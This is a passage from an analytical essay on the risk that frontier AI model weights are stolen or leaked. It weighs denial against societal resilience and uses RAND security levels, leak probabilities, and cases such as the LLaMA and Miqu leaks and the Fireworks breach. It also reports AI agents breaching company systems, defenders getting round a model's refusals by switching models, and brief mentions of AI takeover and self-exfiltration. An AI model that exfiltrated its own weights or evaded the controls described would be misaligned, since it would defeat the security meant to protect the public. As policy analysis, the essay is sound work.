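Each safeguard is much worse than a vault that no thief has yet opened, but the leak removes none of them.

This works well for harms that add up attack by attack, such as those from ransomware, but badly when a single success would be catastrophic. If those hundred groups were trying to start a pandemic, each with the same one-in-eight chance of success, at least one would be practically certain to succeed. To keep the chance of any success to 1%, the safeguards would have to stop all but about one attempt in ten thousand.

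### Spreading the defences across society

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack takes many steps after the attacker has the information. The attacker must get materials and equipment, then do laboratory work that is hard to learn from text. Governments could tighten controls on each of these steps now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and by asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted testing to reach schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and rewards for people who report flaws in these neglected systems.

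Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed. For a water utility, avoidance might mean agreements between countries that make it easier to prosecute hackers. Defence might be a network for sharing warnings with other utilities, and remedy might be a rehearsed plan for restoring supply.

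Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, puts it in place and measures whether it worked. They count leaks and thefts among the reasons to begin, but they want adaptation to complement limits on AI, much as countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate at the same time. They also warn that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm.

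Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been bad at building resilience. It needs legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and early warnings that reach thousands of local organisations, and they say too many people in the American government can block a decision. Even on measures that both camps support, such as outside audits of AI companies, they had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. Denial is tempting partly because a president can restrict an AI company alone and quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking. That may be right in the long run, but it is a weak answer for anyone who expects a dangerous model within a year or two.

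### Why denial gets harder to enforce

Kapoor and Narayanan also object that denial can't stay limited. Toner explains why by distinguishing two kinds of target. A policy can aim at the frontier, meaning whatever the best model can do at the time, or at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Preventing terrorist attacks means controlling fixed capabilities. Training the best model takes more computing power every year, so only a few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of them. But reaching a fixed capability takes less computing power over time, and what once took a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming computer a couple of years later.

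She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments that are serious about denial to restrict open-weight models first and then hosted ones, until officials decide which models anyone may release. They ask supporters of denial where they would stop. They also note that the American government once put export controls on encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. But encryption is an easier case than a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because encryption mostly protects people.

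The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects equally harsh controls for the opposite reason. He argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that once dangerous models are permanently on the internet, a government that wants to stay in control will have to watch everybody, and that keeping the models private would have left people freer. Nobody has good evidence on which path is worse. Kapoor and Narayanan's account fits a danger that grows gradually as training gets cheaper, while Mowshowitz's fits a sudden danger, such as a leak would create.

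Kapoor and Narayanan's two objections to denial are also in tension. They say that when denial fails, it fails disastrously, and that it gains a few months at most because open-weight models follow so closely behind. But if the lead is only a few months, a leak takes away only a few months of protection. Both the harm from a leak and the benefit of guarding the weights grow with the lead. Preparing for a leak makes sense whether the lead is short or long, but a long lead justifies spending more on security than a short one does.

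### Using the delay

In her own proposal, Toner assumes that denial only delays the spread of a capability. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

During the buffer period, she would have governments explain to operators of critical infrastructure what is coming and help them rework their security. Software companies would build the newest models into defensive products before attackers have models as good. For biology, her examples include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better monitoring for outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as sketches of the kind of effort she means.

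She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is limited denial, which delays the point when everyone has the capability. She thinks the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years is valuable. The other is better forecasting, which lets preparation start sooner. She praised AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. On that evidence, she judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

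A leak can shorten only the time defenders have after a model is trained. Suppose forecasters see a capability coming six months before any model has it, and without a leak it would become widely available a year after the first model gains it. Defenders would then have 18 months to prepare. If the weights leak on the day training ends, defenders lose the last 12 months but keep the first six, because there were no weights to steal until then.

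Keeping weights secure long enough to provide a buffer is also easier than keeping them secure permanently. In the earlier example of four developers, the chance of at least one leak is 64% over five years but about 19% over one. A 19% risk is still high if the preparations need the whole year.

Toner accepts that her approach might fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, amid economic upheaval and conflict between states, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even for a single threat, the buffer could prove too short. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might prove very hard to reform. She also leaves out the danger that AI systems themselves take control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none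 of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

She suspects that many advocates of denial want something close to her plan. When pressed, they often say they would delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, and that they worry at least as much about AI takeover as about terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

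### Giving defenders the attackers' models

In July 2026 a group of technology companies made a different argument, that defenders should have the models too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces their campaign to the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The first version of their open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. The page for Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

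The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models are not safe by default, because thieves can breach them, and that relying on a few creates "single points of failure". This concern about many users depending on a few suppliers differs from Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about a chokepoint, by which they mean one barrier standing between all attackers and a capability.

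The signatories' argument has some force if the weights leak, because a small hospital whose hosted model refuses its requests would face a thief whose copy refuses nothing. Publishing the weights would give the hospital the same model as the thief. But it would also give the model to every other attacker at once, as a public leak would, whereas a theft might never happen or might leave the model with a single government.

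Their best-known evidence is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that an AI agent broke into the company's systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. The security team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards made it refuse requests, so the team used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. Fortune (2026) later reported that the refusals came from Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI had traced the attack to a combination of its own models, including one it had not yet released.

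The incident is good evidence that refusals can hamper defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that defenders need models as strong as the attacker's. GLM 5.2 was reportedly on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, so the defenders probably managed with a weaker model than the attacker's. They needed a model that would not refuse the work, and a company could supply one from its own servers by lifting the refusals for defenders it had already checked. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants to be able to act without asking anyone's permission. That freedom helps during an attack, though his business also depends on open models.

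In a reply published on 27 July, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he does not want a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to deploy. He wants mandatory safety tests, for open and closed models alike, to settle the question before release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest too.

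### What each side would still keep from attackers

None of these positions abandons denial completely.

| Position | Main demand | What it would still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Build resilience throughout society | They accept export controls on advanced chips as a modest measure, and short delays that give defenders time to prepare |
| Toner | Use the delay before a capability spreads | New frontier models, for months or years, and perhaps the chips for the largest computing clusters |
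| The open letter | Give defenders models comparable to the attackers' | Closed models, to anyone who extracts their value unlawfully |

Toner and the letter's signatories disagree most about the gap between the best private model and the best public one. Toner wants to use that gap and, where possible, lengthen it. The signatories would shorten it, because many defenders lack the best models while it lasts. Releasing an open model a month earlier would cut a month from the time Toner wants to use.

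Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between them. They favour open releases, but in *AI as Normal Technology* they put these in a separate group of measures that might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise policymakers to pursue that group cautiously. Most of the measures they ask for help whether the weights are private, published or stolen, so this part of the case for planning on a leak is the hardest to dispute.

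### An excuse for weak security

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Someone who favours prevention would see this as a flaw, because the companies are the ones that can make a leak less likely. A company that calls theft inevitable can spend less on security while hospitals and water utilities bear the consequences.

To explain why people think theft is inevitable, Brundage cites, among other examples, Chinese hackers who took millions of highly sensitive security clearance applications from the American government's personnel office. An AI company may doubt that it can protect its model weights if a government could not protect those applications. Brundage noted in 2025 that some AI companies did not even aim to stop the most capable attackers.

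Such pessimism can be self-fulfilling. If it leads four developers each to let their yearly chance of a leak rise from 5% to 10%, the chance of at least one leak within five years rises from 64% to 88%. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the defences meant to take over are mostly not in place yet.

Another excuse is that guarding weights is pointless when rivals can build a similar model cheaply, as many people concluded after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching one of OpenAI's models. Brundage answers that some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train or were trained on very sensitive data. Companies have to develop that protection before they need it.

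Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan ask for weaker security, and Toner's buffer lasts only as long as the weights stay private. A water utility can sensibly plan as if the model had already leaked, because it can't affect the chance of a leak. The developer can't plan that way, because its spending on security does affect that chance.

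## How likely a leak is over the years that matter

The 5% yearly chance in the four-developer example was only an illustration. A realistic figure depends on who wants the weights, how well each developer guards them, and how many other organisations hold a copy. Outsiders know little about any of these, but they know enough to rule out some figures.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

In a 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. It then defined five security levels, each describing the protection a company needs to stop the matching class. The scale draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies.

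| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority |

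RAND's security levels require protection against insiders only from SL3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, which may keep out every opportunistic criminal and still lose its weights to an unhappy employee. To reach SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access. It must reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, make them work through software that resists copying, and protect the weights with two independent layers of security. RAND wants four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the best state hackers may know of many software flaws that are not publicly known.

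RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, which fall broadly into outside intrusion, insiders, suppliers and physical access. Attackers have used the vast majority of them. Strong protection on one route does not protect the others. If a company guards its main copy well but leaves a second on an ordinary server, a thief can take the second.

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Giving a single figure for the chance of theft by a state therefore means taking a side in this dispute.

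### Where the developers stand

AI companies don't usually publish their security levels, so outsiders have to rely on informed guesses. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024) that most leading laboratories were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Fifteen months later, Thiergart thought in *Security* (2025) that most were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower.

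The two guesses are close together, which suggests slow progress, though two people's impressions are weak evidence. Both speakers want companies to spend more on security, and Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group working towards SL5, so neither has much reason to overstate the companies' security. The companies may have improved since May 2025.

The protections that companies promised in 2025 also did not cover the most capable attackers. When Anthropic switched on stricter protections for a new model in May of that year, it said that they did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Google's framework that year recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. On RAND's scale, SL2 does not cover well-resourced terrorists, who have the most obvious use for a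 model that helps make biological weapons. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

### How far off SL5 is

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the requirements for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they had worked out with security staff from leading AI companies. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them.

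Against that attacker they would cut the company's research network off from the outside world entirely. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, where only approved software runs and the hardware limits how fast data can leave. Staff would have to use encrypted drives to carry out anything too large to send at that rate. This is an extreme version of Brundage's idea of a narrow outlet, and companies that spread one training run over several sites might have to stop.

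A model inside such a network also can't answer customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they are considering a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is worth more working inside the company than serving the public. They do not offer a way to protect a commercial product to the same standard.

No company can apply the draft in full yet. It mainly covers measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware, and today's hardware falls short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and chip makers' security promises don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. They also leave AI systems that try to copy out their own weights to later drafts.

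They aim to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which a company could then implement within six months of deciding to. Some companies may never adopt it, and Ladish guessed it would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. So for at least the next two years, one of the most capable states would have a good chance of getting any developer's weights if it made them a top priority.

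### What intruders have reached so far

Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed theft of weights by December 2025. The closest case since then was at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the company's statement that a breach in early October affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts. A Chinese news report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), describes the "incomplete models" as the weights of unfinished models.

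No frontier model is known to be among the models taken. Fireworks has not named their owners, but at least one customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models. Leaking a half-trained variant of a model that anyone can download would add little danger. The culprits were criminals after money, and by 杨's account they wanted access tokens to resell. So ordinary criminals can reach weights at a company that handles them for others, apparently without looking for them. This does not show that they could break into the systems where a leading developer keeps its best model.

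In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, got into Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outside researchers test the company's defences. Cathedral says its agents found ways into sales, personnel and IT software within 12 hours and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic says the agents never reached source code or weights, and that it shut off their access the same day.

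The episode shows that a small team with AI agents can quickly get through a leading developer's outer layer of security. It is much weaker evidence that a thief could reach the weights, because a company at SL3 keeps those on dedicated machines. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so nobody learned how much further a real thief would have got. Anthropic says only that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

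In the same month, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. The device was found around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI says it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

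If the charge is true, this is the insider problem that separates SL2 from SL3, but a microphone can pick up ideas and not weights. Thiergart's example is a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which are also much smaller than a weights file. These cases are better evidence that insiders will steal than that they can get the weights out.

The French company Mistral denied a new breach in September 2026 after somebody offered its code for sale. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, notes that the code looked a lot like material from a leak in May. If the denial is right, somebody was still offering material from the May leak four months later.

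### Whether anyone would know

Cathedral reported what it had done, and the criminals who broke into Fireworks left traces that investigators could follow. A state that stole a frontier model would try to keep the theft secret and leave no traces. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. Ladish notes that most of the targets listed in leaked records of America's National Security Agency never appear in public reports of attacks.

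A company that knows about a breach can still take weeks to learn what it lost. 杨 writes that when Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had confirmed only that the intruders had reached internal secrets and had found no sign that model data had leaked. A month later it added the unfinished weights to the losses. An early statement that nobody touched the weights deserves less trust than one made after a full investigation. Alarms may not help much when the intruder has genuine credentials. In *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account of the damage, Uber says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data and that its alerts never fired.

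A record with no known thefts is stronger evidence of low risk when more thefts become public. In the earlier example, four developers have a 36% chance of going five years without a theft if each faces a 5% risk per year, and a 95% chance if each faces a 0.26% risk. If every theft becomes known, a clean record therefore favours the lower figure by about 2.6 to 1. If only one theft in five becomes public, the chances of a clean record rise to 82% and 99%, so it favours the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

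People would quickly notice a frontier model on a download site, so RAND's count of only one or two public leaks by 2024 is reasonable evidence that such leaks are uncommon. But we can't infer from that count how many models foreign intelligence services have secretly copied.

The law does little to close the gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It counts theft of weights as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign government without having to report it to California.

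The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter. Companies that sign it agree to report a theft of weights within five days. But signing is voluntary, the reports go to regulators rather than the public, and the five days start only when the developer learns of the theft.

### More holders, more ways to lose the weights

A commercial model's weights rarely stay in one place. The developer may run the model in several cloud companies' data centres, and may give copies to partners or to a government that wants to test or use the model. In 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops. Each extra copy adds its holder's leak rate to the developer's.

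Suppose that each of the four developers has a 5% yearly chance of losing the weights from its own systems, and shares them with two outside companies that each have a 2% chance. The yearly chance for one developer's model is then

1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 8.8%,

and the chance that at least one of the four models leaks within five years rises from 64% to 84%. The outside companies in this example are more careful than the developer, but the whole increase comes from them, and the developer could have avoided it by keeping the weights to itself.

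Holders also have suppliers of their own. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the second Fireworks breach began at an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. By trusting Fireworks, Notion had also trusted that provider, perhaps without knowing it existed. Notion heard about the incident on 2 November and cut its connection, but it learned only on 6 November, nearly two weeks after the break-in, that the intruders might have reached its customers' data. Hosts that serve many developers are attractive targets because one breach can expose many customers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the AI agent that broke into the company in July reached internal datasets and several credentials, although the company found no sign that anyone had tampered with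 the public models it hosts.

Ladish gives an older example, the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers obtained many of the plans, partly by breaking into less secure firms on the project and moving from those to others. Both leaks that RAND counts also involved models the developers had already shared with selected outsiders.

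A developer with poor security could lower the risk of a leak by moving its only copy of the weights to a cloud company with better security, and an agency that routinely guards state secrets may be safer than either. But leaving a copy behind, or making one for convenience, only adds risk. Thiergart and colleagues' rule that each enclave must sit in one building follows from the same reasoning.

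### Turning judgements into a yearly figure

People who forecast weight theft more often describe how it might happen than give a yearly probability. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has China steal an American company's best model in February 2027. The theft is one step in a story, which can be plausible without being likely. Ladish thinks more generally that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but that doing so takes a lot of resources, so they have to choose their targets.

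We can turn his view into a rough number by multiplying the chance that a top state makes a developer a priority in a given year by the chance that it then succeeds. Suppose it succeeds half the time, which is generous to a company between SL2 and SL4. The 5% figure then means that a top state makes each developer a priority about one year in ten. That looks low for companies building what may become the most valuable technology in the world. If it were one year in three, each developer's yearly chance of theft would be about 17%, and the chance of at least one theft among the four developers in five years would be 97%.

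Someone who agrees with RAND's more optimistic experts would put the success rate far lower. At one in twenty, even an operation every year against every developer only brings the estimate back to the 5% figure. The estimate therefore depends more on the disagreement about the top of RAND's scale than on anything in the public record.

RAND's experts scored the likelihood that a single operation would succeed, and RAND warns that the overall likelihood of a leak is higher when many attempts are likely. Five attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, give a yearly chance of about 23%. AI may be reducing the effort each attempt takes. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's report in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack roughly 30 organisations, and Cathedral's agents needed less than a day. RAND's scores date from 2024, before both of these, and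 RAND expected some routes to become easier.

An estimate of 5% per developer per year for theft by anyone is therefore more likely too low than too high. A leak that puts the weights on the open internet is much less likely, because the attackers most likely to succeed are states, which have reasons to keep stolen weights to themselves.

Better security will probably come too late to change the five-year figure much. Suppose that all four developers stay at 5% for three years, then adopt SL5 and drop to 0.26% for the remaining two. The chance of at least one theft is

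1 − 0.95^12 × 0.9974^8 ≈ 47%,

compared with 64% if nothing improves. Nearly all of the 47% comes from the first three years. The improvement also applies only to models that the developers keep on an isolated network, so any dangerous model that they sell over the internet would stay at something closer to the old rate.

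## When one theft arms everyone and when it does not

In the example of four developers, the 64% chance of at least one theft within five years includes thefts by a state that keeps the file to itself, which arm only that state. A theft arms later attackers only if the file spreads beyond the first thief.

### Why a thief might keep the file

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the American government could handle AI threats, includes a scenario in which a state steals a powerful model's weights to gain superpower status. That state would lose most of its advantage if it published the weights, because its rivals and domestic enemies would get the model too. Publication would also expose the theft, and the developer could compare the published file with its own, look for how the thief got in and close off that route. The thief would then lose its chance to steal next year's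 model.

Some thieves would lose less by publishing the weights. A government that already has an equally good model gives up little by publishing a stolen one, and it might want to hurt a rival country whose AI companies depend on selling access. An employee who takes the weights on principle may want everyone to have them. A criminal group wants money, so it needs to find customers.

### Resale and rental

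The trade in hacking tools gives some idea of how stolen weights might change hands. Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones that combines 23 exploits, or programs that take advantage of software flaws. Google's researchers, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google's Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026), tracked its use through 2025. A surveillance company's customer used it first, against carefully chosen targets, followed by a suspected Russian espionage group that used it against Ukrainians, and finally by criminals operating from China, who used it in broad campaigns.

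Google does not know how the kit passed between them but suspects an active second-hand market. CyberScoop reports that the security firm iVerify has some evidence that the kit began as an American government tool. A separate case provides firmer evidence of a second-hand market. An American court jailed a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris for selling exploits to a Russian broker. According to VPNCentral's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies*, the US Treasury says this broker acquired at least eight tools made only for the American government and its allies, and sold them to at least one unauthorised user. Nobody has proved that Coruna was one of those tools.

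Coruna reached only three known groups in about ten months. Apple had fixed all of the flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), so the kit threatened only phones with older software.

Every buyer of stolen model weights can resell the file, so a thief who wants a steady income would do better to keep it and rent out use of the model, as AI companies do. Criminals already trade in this kind of access, and the Fireworks intruders were after it. 杨 adds that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant warned in November of rapid growth in such attacks, which have cost some companies more than $100,000 in a single day.

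A thief who rented out access to the model would arm the customers, who might number in the hundreds. Police could shut the service down by seizing its servers, though a copy of the model might survive elsewhere.

### A second theft

A thief also has employees, contractors and suppliers, any of whom may lose the file or take it. America's National Security Agency (NSA) lost control of EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it along with other NSA tools, and nobody has publicly established how.

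In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers tried to auction the hacking tools they had. They found hardly any buyers, and on 14 April 2017 they published one of the tools, EternalBlue, for free. Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry locked people's files, demanded payment and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

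NotPetya followed on 27 June. It got into companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then spread through their networks, partly using EternalBlue. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on the Russian military. As far as anyone knows, North Korea had no part in the theft from the NSA, and its hackers needed only to download the stolen code.

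Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, a month before the publication, reportedly because the NSA had warned the company. Many organisations had not installed the patch by May. A developer that knows its weights have been stolen could also warn the people most at risk, but it could not offer them as complete a fix, because a capable model can look for new flaws, whereas EternalBlue relied on a particular one that Microsoft could fix.

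In one respect, stolen weights are harder to take from a thief than stolen hacking tools, because using them doesn't hand over the file. An exploit has to run against the victim's computer, where somebody may capture it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group was using some of the NSA's tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, and may have rebuilt them from an attack it had observed. A stolen model stays on the thief's own machines and only its output reaches the victim, although a victim who collected enough answers might distil a weaker copy.

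### How much the delay is worth

Suppose that each of the four developers has a 5% yearly chance of losing its model to a thief who at first keeps it secret. The thief then has some yearly chance of losing, selling or publishing the file in a way that puts it online. Write a for the rate of the theft and b for the rate of the onward leak. Averaged over all the dates on which the theft might happen, the chance that one developer's model is public after T years is

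1 − (b·e^(−aT) − a·e^(−bT)) / (b − a).

A 5% yearly chance makes a about 0.051. If the thief has a 10% yearly chance of letting the file out, b is about 0.105, and the chance for one developer over five years is about 5%. The chance that at least one of the four models is public is then

1 − 0.948^4 ≈ 19%.

The chance of a public leak falls to about 2% if the thief's yearly chance of letting the model leak is 1%, and rises to about 52% if it is 50%. The chance of at least one theft is 64% in all three cases. Someone who thinks states guard stolen models well can therefore accept the 64% chance of theft and still expect a public leak to be unlikely.

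A public leak will come sooner if a thief shares the file with five agencies, or if two thieves each take a copy, because the holders' leak rates add up. The formula also covers only public leaks that begin with a secret theft, and neither of the two known public leaks of leading models began that way.

### Two leaks by people the developer trusted

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Applicants had to agree not to use the models commercially, and according to CyberScoop, Meta approved applications case by case. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests.

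The restriction lasted about a week. A user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted the smallest and largest models as a torrent, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so sharing it requires no central server. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Other people built on the models almost at once. By 10 March a programmer had written software that ran the smallest one on a laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples for less than $600. Vicuna's developers respected Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their fine-tuned weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to the original weights, which anyone could download by then. In July Meta published a successor, Llama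 2, for anyone to use.

Miqu, a Mistral model, also appeared on 4chan, in January 2024. The Decoder reports that in most early tests it equalled or beat the company's strongest open-weight model, and in one it beat every model except GPT-4. Some users guessed that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

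The customer's copy was quantised, meaning Mistral had rounded the weights to make the file smaller, and it carried a watermark. A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy leaked, and the prospect of being identified may deter some insiders, though it did not stop this one.

In both cases the leaker had apparently received the file with the developer's consent, or got it from someone who had, so no one had to defeat the developer's security. A leak of this kind reaches the public on the first day, without the delay there would be if a thief kept the file secret.

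### Why the counts of leaks and thefts differ

RAND counts one or two leaks, LLaMA and arguably Miqu, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed theft. The two are compatible because the report treats theft and leakage as separate ways of losing the weights, and neither LLaMA nor Miqu is known to have involved a break-in. RAND probably says "arguably" because Miqu was an old model in a reduced form.

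The Fireworks breach came after the earlier count of zero. The intruders reached some customers' unfinished weights, so a new count on the same terms might be higher. No one has reported those weights appearing in public.

So the public record contains two public leaks without a known theft and one probable theft without a public leak. No known break-in at a developer has led to a model that anyone can download. EternalBlue was stolen and then published, which is good evidence that this can happen to a secret that a capable state wants to keep, but one case is little evidence of how often it would happen to weights.

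### What takedowns achieved

Meta (2023) tried to get LLaMA removed by sending GitHub a copyright complaint on 20 March 2023. Under an American law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts other people's files can protect itself from liability by removing material when the copyright owner complains. GitHub groups a project with the copies other users have made of it. Because the group in Meta's complaint had more than 100 members and Meta alleged that most of them infringed its rights in the same way, GitHub applied the complaint to all 403 members.

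One letter therefore removed hundreds of pages from a popular site. That made LLaMA harder to find for the merely curious, and it warned companies with lawyers not to build products on it. But the torrent had been running for more than two weeks, and no company could shut it down. A notice also couldn't remove copies from private drives or deter anyone who already intended to break the law.

Mistral seems not to have tried to get Miqu taken down. Mensch commented on the model's Hugging Face page, suggesting that whoever posted it might consider giving credit. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the same page, one user asked the site to contact Mistral before removing anything, since the company "seems to not care". The model was old, and the leak had brought Mistral some flattering attention.

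LLaMA is thus the only real test of takedowns, and that attempt was slow and involved a model that frightened few people. A faster attempt might work better, at least briefly. A terabyte takes about 22 hours to download over a 100-megabit home connection. In the first hours of a torrent, the original uploader may be the only person with the complete file, and if they go offline before sharing every piece, nobody can finish the download. Developers could agree in advance with hosting sites and internet providers on whom to call and what to block. Governments could make it a crime to share a model that helps people make biological weapons. Copyright law is a weak tool for that purpose, and lawyers dispute whether it covers weights at all.

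Acting quickly has a drawback, because a notice from the developer confirms to everyone that the file is genuine. Once a few hundred people have complete copies, the developer may gain little by sending more notices, for the reason Bostrom gives.

### When outsiders get the use of a model but not the file

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It held the model back from general release because the model was skilled at attacking computers, but gave about 40 companies access so they could strengthen their defences. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

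*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was online from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the training-data company Mercor. Those hackers thus helped people they may never have met, as the fourth premise predicts, though with ordinary data rather than model weights.

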